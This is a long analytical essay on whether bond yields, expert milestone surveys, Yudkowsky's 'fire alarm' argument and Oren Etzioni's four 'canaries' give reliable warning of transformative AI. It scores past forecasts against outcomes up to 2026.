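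| Date | US 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| Peak between 1998 and 2001 | 4.40% |
| November 2021 | −0.44% |
| January 2023 | 1.42% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.93% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% |
| 20 August 2026 | 3.02% |
| 24 September 2026 | About 2.95% |

In August 2026 the US government auctioned 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that maturity since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*). At that ten-year yield, the line that Chow and colleagues fitted would predict growth of about 4% a year for a decade. The United States last grew that fast for several years in a row in the late 1990s.

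The 30-year yield rose by about 1.5 percentage points between January 2023 and September 2026. If AI were the only cause, the model would imply a chance of transformative AI of around 1.5% a year, or one in four within twenty years. But several other factors could also have raised the yield.

Expected inflation cannot explain much, because inflation-protected bonds already compensate for it. On 20 August ordinary 30-year bonds yielded 5.26%, implying average inflation of only 2.24%. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ten-year yields after late February 2026 was in real rates. Inflation can still matter indirectly, through central banks that raise rates to fight it. Halperin thought in March 2026 that this was probably the main reason rates had climbed since the pandemic (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).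 The timing supports that view for 2023. More than two-thirds of the rise had happened by October of that year, and about half of this early rise had reversed by September 2024.

Real yields jumped after the American tariffs of April 2025 and again after the war with Iran began, as Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* shows. The nominal 30-year Treasury yield hit its lowest point in a year on 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, and its highest on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). That turning point has no obvious connection to AI.

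The more long-term debt a government sells, the higher the yield it has to offer. In August 2026 the US Treasury doubled its purchases of its own long-term bonds, and 30-year yields briefly fell by 0.09 percentage points. This suggests that the supply of bonds affects yields, though it doesn't show how much of the rise since 2023 comes from deficits. It also means that the government is now influencing the yields used as a warning sign.

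Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Halperin mentioned a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta, and thought such borrowing was probably already raising interest rates. Although this borrowing is related to AI, companies borrow because they expect profits, which they could earn in an ordinary boom like that of the late 1990s.

In March, Halperin said the yield, then 2.75%, was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He still saw no sign that investors expected explosive growth within ten years, or perhaps even twenty.

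### Yields around model releases

Long-run averages mix all these causes together. Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi, now at Cornell, tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at what happens to bonds when a new model comes out. The first version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They reported in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025) that yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds fell, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Chow and colleagues' theory suggests the opposite, that impressive new models should push yields up.

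Andrews and Farboodi's July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and leaves out DeepSeek. Yields typically start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already have the model, and are still lower six weeks afterwards. To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The fall was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release, but over 30 days it was not significant once they allowed for having tested many kinds of bond.

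They then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier or later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that moved the forecast earlier. Yields changed little around the other 13. They did not rise, perhaps because those releases were not very disappointing. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040 still went up slightly around them.

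What the falls mean is much less clear. In a simple model where everyone is alike, each release lowered expected growth in consumption by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. But a probability cannot fall by 2.93 points unless it was at least that high to begin with, and Chow and colleagues had read the rates of early 2023 as implying almost no chance at all. The two readings can't both be right. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the sizes surprising and the model's assumptions implausible, and their revision sets out three alternatives:

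- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose income. Caleb Maresca published a model of this kind in 2026.
- The gains may go to rich households, which save more of what they get and so push rates down, as Ricardo Caballero has argued.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer. This is the explanation in Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

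The last of these should also make it cheaper to insure against an American default, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of that insurance. The others have some indirect support. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. We would expect roughly this pattern if investors care about who will collect the profits, though other explanations are possible.

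In all three alternatives, good news about AI lowers government bond yields. This weakens the original indicator, because a low yield is then no evidence that investors expect little from AI. The theory is unsettled even within one economist's work. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), people compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough.

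### Would anyone place the bet?

Several readers of the 2023 post doubted that bond prices reflected any view about AI. One argued that prices only combine what traders think, and that traders had not assigned a probability to transformative AI. Another pointed out that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street bets the firm's money on interest rates several years ahead. Kotok's account of the Treasury's purchases offers some support for these doubts. The government could not find enough sellers in September 2026, and he suspects that many holders keep long-term bonds to match payments they have promised to make decades from now, which requires no opinion about AI.

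Chow and colleagues replied that ignorance on this scale would leave too much profit unclaimed. They estimated that a rise of three percentage points in rates would cut the value of American government bonds by about $2 trillion, and that $1 trillion in profit was available on long-term bonds alone. They advised anyone who expected AI soon to bet on rising yields. That bet has done well so far. By their rule of thumb, a fund of long inflation-protected bonds would have lost about 30% of its price since January 2023, not counting interest. But the bet would have made just as much money if central banks and a war had caused the whole rise in yields.

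The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest thing to a test of how quickly investors respond to an unfamiliar danger. US stocks began to crash on 20 February 2020, two weeks after some readers had started stocking up on food. One reader saw this delay as a clear failure, but another noted that 21 February was the first day that three countries outside China each reported at least ten new cases, which makes the timing look quite reasonable.

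Another objection is that the winnings may be useless, because AI could kill everyone or make everyone too rich to need them. Chow and colleagues answered that most paths to transformative AI would give other investors time to notice, so the bet could pay out before it arrived. Someone who expects transformative AI soon can also gain by borrowing, without waiting for other investors to notice. A person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average, and should keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100%. But a few such people cannot borrow enough to move a $17 trillion market. A reader of Chow and colleagues' companion piece, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, added that no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

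They also considered the possibility that only a small elite would benefit. They argued that rates would rise even if only the rich expected a windfall, because the rich have more influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth could not happen without benefits throughout the economy. The first argument looks weaker than it did in 2023, because it assumes that the winners would save less, whereas in Caballero's model they save more.

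Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Some of it may consist of goods that do not exist yet. If AI led to a treatment that added thirty healthy years to a life, people might save heavily to afford it, however rich they expected to be.

### Which readings could mean something

A 30-year real yield of 3% can't serve as a warning of transformative AI. With a war, new tariffs, heavy borrowing and central banks wary of inflation, such a yield would be unsurprising whether or not transformative AI was close, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. It is also well below the 4.40% yield of the dot-com years, and no economic transformation followed them.

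A much higher yield would be easier to interpret. Under the model, if investors had come to see an even chance of transformative AI within ten years, the yield would have risen from 1.6% to about 8%, nearly twice the record for these bonds. Ordinary causes could hardly push it that high unless people began to doubt that the government would repay, and the price of default insurance would help reveal such doubts. Yields have not risen that far. The claim that transformative AI would not arrive within ten years runs until January 2033, so it is still undecided. If AI sets off explosive growth before then while yields are still near 3%, the indicator will have failed.

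Even at its best, the indicator can detect only extreme outcomes. Halperin said in March that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. Growth during the industrial revolution was far slower than that, so a transformation on the same scale could begin without visibly affecting bond yields.

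## The 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues surveyed AI researchers about when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey took place soon after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and more than six years before ChatGPT was released.

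A milestone counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any laboratory did. Many of the descriptions were quite exact. For example, a robot had to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee, and a program had to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time using only a video of the screen.

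Each respondent saw four milestones picked at random, so only 24 to 52 people judged each one. Some estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching a milestone to hit 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions produced different answers, though they should match. The medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) give 28 of the 32 milestones even odds or better within ten years when respondents estimated years, but only 16 when they estimated chances. Grace and colleagues combined both sets of answers and found 20 milestones with even odds or better within ten years.

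### Every task by 2061, every job by 2138

The larger forecasts are even less consistent with each other. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance of it by 2061. For full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the forecast reached 50% only in 2138. Since an occupation consists of tasks, full automation should not take 77 years longer. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

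Forecasts for single tasks also conflicted with the forecast for all tasks. On the year question, the median wait was 40 years for AI that could do every task, but 50 years for AI that could prove publishable theorems and 50 for AI that could do an AI researcher's job. These medians cannot all be right, because AI that could do every task could also do those two. Different people answered these questions, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves.

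Grace and colleagues hoped that the milestones due within ten years would show how reliable the experts were, and so help readers decide how much to trust the date of 2061. They did not present the milestones as warning signs.

### Nine expected, ten met

In February 2023 Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the answers to the year question. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but a milestone counted as "feasible" if a laboratory could achieve it within a year, so he used the forecasts for five and a half years. Levermore (2023) estimated that respondents had expected about 9 milestones by then and judged that 10 had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, up from 0.19 before two verdicts were corrected. It would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.29 if every forecast had been sooner by the same factor.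 He concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

Levermore gave several caveats. He counted only public achievements, so he may have missed things that laboratories could do or had done in private. His verdicts were partly subjective, and he gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met. He also rounded the forecasts down, which made the experts look more cautious than they were. If respondents gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he treated its chance at five and a half years as 10%. Finally, accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

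With so few milestones, a single verdict can noticeably change the score. Levermore marked the high-school history essay milestone as not met, just as Microsoft was releasing a version of its Bing search engine that used GPT-4. Counting that milestone as met moves the score from 0.21 to 0.24.

The experts' score of 0.21 is also only slightly better than that of a forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which nine. Giving every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. To test whether the experts knew which areas would move fastest, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, and the score worsened to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. So the experts knew something about the order, but about half as much as his test suggested.

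### The list in December 2026

The ten years ended in mid-2026, so the chance question can now be scored too. The tables give the year by which the median respondent expected even odds of success, the median chance of success by mid-2026, and the year in which a system first plausibly met the description. Most verdicts up to 2023 follow Levermore or *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which Alexander scored the list later in 2023 with the help of three judges. "Not shown" means no clear public demonstration exists, a stricter standard than feasibility.

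These are the 20 milestones to which the combined forecast gave even odds within ten years:

| Milestone | Even odds by | Chance by mid-2026 | Year met | System or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | 2019 | Pluribus |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 90% | Not shown | Few laboratories have tried |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 2020 | 50% | 2021 | Image classifiers |
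| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 2021 | 70% | Not shown | AlphaStar came close in 2019 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | 40% | Not shown | EfficientZero (2021) used two hours |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 50% | 2022, disputed | Perhaps not the kind of program the question meant |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 50% | 2022 | ChatGPT |
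| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 | 55% | Not shown | Robots fold clothes, but slowly |
| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | 40% | Disputed | Voice bots work, but may annoy customers more than staff do |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 50% | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 2024 | 25% | 2023, disputed | GPT-4, which had met most objects in training |
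| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | 30% | 2022, disputed | Whisper, which learned from captioned audio |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 65% | 2022 | Whisper |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 50% | 2023, disputed | ElevenLabs, but the test needs an expert listener |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | 2020, disputed | Agent57, on the standard set of 57 games |
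| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 57.5% | Not shown | Needs general-purpose robot hands |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 50% | 2021 | Codex |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 50% | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 40% | 2022 | ChatGPT |

The other 12 had less than even odds within ten years on the combined forecast, although the year question alone put several of them at 2026 or earlier:

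| Milestone | Even odds by | Chance by mid-2026 | Year met | System or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2024 | 10% | Not shown | Go programs train on far more games |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 50% | 2021 | Neural radiance fields |
| Play any new computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 2026 | 25% | Not shown | Difficult games count too |
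| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 30% | 2026 | Honor's running robot |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 27.5% | 2025, disputed | An AI song topped a country download chart |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 2026 | 60% | 2023, disputed | A fake Drake song fooled many, but a person wrote it |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 30% | 2022 | ChatGPT |
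| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | 20% | 2020, disputed | AI Feynman, using data that people supplied |
| Decipher a new language from one bilingual text | 2036 | 20% | Not shown | No public test against a team of experts |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2046 | 1% | Not shown | Quality is hard to separate from publicity |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 5% | 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
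| Produce and prove publishable theorems routinely | 2066 | 5% | 2026, disputed | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic |

AI has clearly met 13 of the 32 milestones. Another 10 are disputed, and 9 lack a clear demonstration. The chances the respondents gave in the two tables add up to 12.9, which is almost exactly right if no disputed milestone counts. If most of the disputed milestones count, the respondents were too cautious.

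The respondents did much worse at predicting which milestones AI would meet. AI clearly met 9 of the 20 milestones they thought more likely than not (45%) and 4 of the other 12 (33%). Counting the disputed cases as met raises those shares to 75% and 67%. The Brier score for the chance question is 0.26 if the disputed milestones count as failures and 0.32 if they count as successes, leaving out the theorems because the best-known proofs came after mid-2026. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. The Putnam competition and *Angry Birds* alone contribute 0.05 to the respondents' score.

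### Laundry before the Putnam

Respondents expected robots to fold laundry about thirty years before AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. This result came about 25 years earlier than forecast. Robots have folded laundry in many demonstrations, but five years after the forecast date, no company has clearly shown one that matches a shop employee's speed.

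If AI has reached the theorem milestone, it did so about 40 years earlier than forecast. AI helped to prove a series of famous conjectures in the second half of 2026, but the milestone requires AI to think up the theorems as well, routinely and without help. For AI researchers' own jobs, the median estimate was a 0% chance of full automation within ten years and 1% within twenty. Nobody has automated the whole job, but AI was already doing a growing share of it by 2026. In the survey's forecasts, truck driving had a 50% chance of full automation by 2026, forty years before AI research.

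Physical tasks tended to come later than intellectual ones, but running was an exception. In April 2026 a two-legged robot from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes, faster than the human record of about 57. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, which also beats the human record. The robots ran on a separate track, but the milestone arrived almost exactly when answers to the year question had predicted. Running repeats much the same movement thousands of times, unlike folding laundry, where every heap is different.

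Five of the nine milestones that nobody has clearly demonstrated involve games. Games were a common test of AI in 2016, but the largest laboratories later turned to language models. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, though it did not play from video of the screen and could not reliably beat the best players. The survey counts a milestone as met if a well-funded laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to, which is probably true of winning at *Angry Birds*. Some of the game milestones may therefore seem unmet only because laboratories have not been interested in them.

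Games have still been hard for general-purpose models. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could play *Pokémon*, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old without special fine-tuning. In 2016, responses to the year question gave even odds that by 2026 AI could do something much broader, which was to learn any new game within ten minutes.

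### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace and several new colleagues repeated the survey twice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, kept all the original milestones, including any that AI had already reached.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even odds of AI that can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
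| Even odds of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2022 respondents put several milestones in the future that AI had already met. Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Grouping unfamiliar pictures and writing simple Python, both met in 2021, got 2025. Filming a scene from a new angle got 2027, although Alexander's scoring of the 2016 survey dates it to 2021. (He leaves it out when he scores the 2022 survey.)

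Questions about things that already existed may have confused respondents. But Alexander notes that ChatGPT appeared a few months after the 2022 survey closed and, according to his judges, met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years. He counted nine milestones met by 2023, all earlier than the 2022 respondents had expected, and eight of them before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

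The 2022 panel was chosen in the same way as the 2016 panel but did much worse. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If a moderately hard task is achieved in 2022, a forecast of "about six years" looks prescient when made in 2016 but foolish when made in 2022. The median forecast date became three years later between the two surveys, halfway between no change, if respondents had kept the same dates, and six years, if they had kept the same waits. This resembles the pattern Armstrong and Sotala found in older predictions, and it means the good total in 2023 was partly luck.

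Between the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which followed ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 nearer milestones moved only one year earlier on average. They moved earlier for 21 milestones and later for 11. Grace and colleagues also compared the forecasts for 18 of these tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 now had later dates.

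A larger sample did not correct the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected around 250 estimates for each task, compared with a few dozen in 2016, but respondents still expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Expertise in building AI may not help much with such questions. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would be able to do every task.

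### Questions with stricter rules

The word "feasible" causes some of the trouble, because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done if it had tried. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that instead asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", over horizons of one, five and ten years. It reports that the 2019 respondents expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. This is surprising, because public achievement should come no earlier than feasibility.

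Metaculus goes further and writes resolution criteria for each question. Of a separate set of 111 Metaculus questions on AI progress, 69 had resolved by June 2023. People can score the forecasts on those questions, even if the forecasts were poor. By contrast, it is still arguable after ten years whether ten of Grace's 32 milestones have been met.

Metaculus's forecasters are also regularly graded. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the forecasts with a simple formula that predicts an event from how often it has happened before. The forecasters beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI, about 70% as much. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about it. These results don't show that the forecasters would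 have predicted in 2016 that AI would do mathematics before laundry.

### Fair dates in the wrong order

The number of milestones met is a reasonable measure of the overall pace of progress. If AI had met only three of the 32 by mid-2026, that would have been good evidence of slower progress than the field's researchers expected. But the total counts folding a shirt and proving a new theorem equally, though they have very different consequences. A total of 13 could describe a world full of household robots or one in which AI does advanced mathematics.

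The order of the milestones matters to anyone who uses an early one as warning of a later one. In 2024, three years after the forecast date, robots still could not fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. Someone who trusted the survey's order would have concluded that Putnam-level mathematics was still decades away, but it arrived the next year. A missing milestone is reassuring only if the later ability depends on it, and proving theorems does not depend on manual dexterity. Grace and colleagues never asked which milestones depended on which others, so readers could not tell from the list whether an unmet milestone was a prerequisite for later ones or just an unrelated hard task.

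The list was misleading as a sequence of warnings, although it was informative about the total number of milestones met. It also gives little reason to trust the date of 2061. By 2026, a forecast for 2051 or 2066 could only have been proven wrong by the milestone being met early. Even so, respondents gave the Putnam and theorem milestones a 5% chance each of being met within ten years. AI met the Putnam milestone in that time and arguably met the theorem milestone a few months later. Both bear more directly on whether AI can do scientific work than any milestone the respondents expected sooner.

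## Oren Etzioni's canaries and the dispute over fire alarms

A warning sign is of little use unless people agree that they have seen it. In October 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people would never agree that they had seen a warning sign of AGI. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, quoted the essay's warning that people who wait for certainty will mostly act too late.

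Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time.

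His explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. But everyone hears the alarm and knows the others have heard it too, so people can leave without embarrassment.

### Why AGI would have only smoke

Yudkowsky thought the evidence for AGI would always be like the smoke, because even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Everyone else knew less and was even less likely to see these breakthroughs coming.

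Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with today's tools. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But frontier work feels difficult every year, so a researcher who waits for it to feel easy will get no warning.

An impressive result is ambiguous too, because it may show only that the task was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky took this view of Deep Blue's chess victory. He found DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo more worrying because its methods were more general. But he said nobody could know whether AlphaGo meant AGI was ten years away without watching a thousand Earths go through the same events.

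Yudkowsky chose the stories about Wright and Fermi for their outcome, so they can't show how often experts are this wrong. He admitted that people had also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away. Better evidence came from a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that later became part of Metaculus's checklist.

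His main prediction was that no sign would produce general agreement ten, five or even two years before AGI. He also expected heads of major AI laboratories to keep writing articles that dismissed the danger, and thought any public panic would be a coincidence, set off by something like a Hollywood film.

### Do fire alarms work like that?

Katja Grace (2021), who had led the survey of AI researchers, agreed with about half of the essay. In *Beyond fire alarms* she disputed its account of fire alarms, and so the idea that people need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop were in its restaurant, where some customers had hoped to finish their meals.

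Grace thinks that when fire alarms work, they do so for several ordinary reasons. They wake people, they are unbearably loud, and in a school or dormitory, anyone who stays inside will annoy somebody in authority. They also give a cautious person a reason to leave that they can cite other than their own fear. Similarly, she thought it was easier to ask a friend "have you seen GPT-3?" than to say that AI seems scary. Evidence of this kind can build up gradually, without a single moment that convinces everybody.

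Her evidence about alarms is thin, consisting largely of videos and a month of Twitter posts. Her historical cases are stronger. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. But a smaller group of scientists had already been worried and investigating. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few researchers and grew despite opposition from others. Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not make Japan surrender immediately, and the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

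These cases show that people can act on a danger without agreeing on a single sign, but not that they will act fast enough. Countries could ban ozone-depleting chemicals in stages because the ozone layer was thinning over years. Grace admitted that the usual process of gathering and debating evidence did not look obviously adequate for AGI. She also pointed out that fire alarms exist because people built them. An institution could likewise decide in advance, while nobody is under pressure, which result would make it stop.

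### Four canaries

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought there would be clear signs. In February 2020 he published *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* in MIT Technology Review. Miners once took canaries underground because the birds collapsed from bad air before people did, and Etzioni named four developments that would serve the same purpose:

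- AI that formulates its own learning problems. A person who wants to drive will make a plan, notice that their parking is poor and practise it. In machine learning, people did all of this and left only the final calculation to the machine.
- Self-driving cars that drive as well as people. Cars that merely reduced accidents in limited use would not count.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues across a wide range of cases. Reading medical scans would not be enough.
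- A substantive conversation on a rich topic with an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa.

Etzioni left out games because people do most of the work of turning a game into a problem that a computer can solve. AlphaZero had learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, but had not substantially broadened its abilities since 2017. Leaving out games has held up well, since Deep Blue's victory foretold little. He also left out the full Turing test, reasoning that a machine able to pass it would already have reached human level.

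In an interview that October, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni said he had wanted to make a speculative argument more empirical. He said that AI was a lot closer than people had thought if the signs appeared, but that dangerous AI was still hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries" away if they did not. The interview came four months after OpenAI described GPT-3, and Etzioni said none of the signs had appeared yet.

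### "Ample time"

Etzioni wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and agree on what AI must never do. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected most strongly to this claim in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, his paragraph-by-paragraph reply to the article. He agreed that AI doctors, or machines that set their own learning problems, would be real signs. But he argued that these would be so hard to achieve that human-level AI would follow soon after, and the preparations might take many years. He compared Etzioni's policy to cutting the budget for pandemics until an outbreak has begun.

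Etzioni had also likened planning for an unlikely AI catastrophe to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving could bring an infinite loss. Kokotajlo replied that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was far greater than the daily chance of a car accident, and people still wear seat belts. A reader added that some safety research is useful only if it comes early, such as finding out which approaches to AI are easiest to control.

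The objection is strongest if all four signs arrive together. If they arrive years apart, the first could leave plenty of time even if the last left almost none. Etzioni did not say which sign he expected first, or how many years he meant by "ample".

### Conversation and self-directed learning

The conversation sign appeared first. Etzioni had told Alexa that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa could not answer. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, two years and nine months after the article, could handle such questions and discuss history or medicine at length. No other sign had clearly appeared within three years of the article. Read very literally, the conversation sign depends on Alexa itself, which Amazon began to rebuild around large language models in 2025.

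Etzioni could object that fluent conversation is not understanding. In the Stanford interview, he said he would begin a serious Turing test with the full SAT, including the essay, before any chat about films or the weather. GPT-4 did well on the SAT in 2023, so adding the SAT requirement would have delayed the sign by only a few months.

Etzioni's sign that AI can formulate its own learning problems is harder to score. He called it probably his most interesting sign, and described a program that decides what to learn, labels the data and defines what counts as an error. By 2026 AI agents could do much of this while running research projects, though people usually still chose the overall goal. But his original description began with a personal motive, such as wanting to be independent of one's parents, and no test can show whether a machine has one. In 2020 Kokotajlo agreed with him that AI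 probably would not formulate its own learning problems within ten years. If a personal motive isn't required, both men were too cautious.

### Self-driving cars

Less than eight months after the article appeared, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

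Waymo's driverless cars have a good crash record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The company was assessing its own product, but American law requires it to report crashes to the government, which makes it harder to leave out bad ones. The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, fewer than one death would be expected from human drivers over the same distance.

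Etzioni's standard was human-level driving, and he was particularly worried about unusual situations. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, maps those areas first and has staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of its cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. Within its territory Waymo is probably better than people at avoiding crashes, but it hasn't shown that it can drive wherever they can, such as on an unfamiliar road in another state.

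### AI doctors

The best-known experiment with an AI doctor is *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, by Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025). Actors playing patients consulted by text chat with either Google's AI system AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. Across 159 scenarios, AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than the doctors. Specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26. But the doctors could not see or examine the patients, and most doctors are not used to text chat.

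*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur et al., 2026) describes a small study with real patients at a Boston hospital. AMIE, the AI being tested, interviewed 100 people by text before their appointments while a supervisor watched. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know which lists were the AI's rated its lists and the doctors' about equally, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. Every patient then saw a doctor, so the study doesn't show what would have happened without one.

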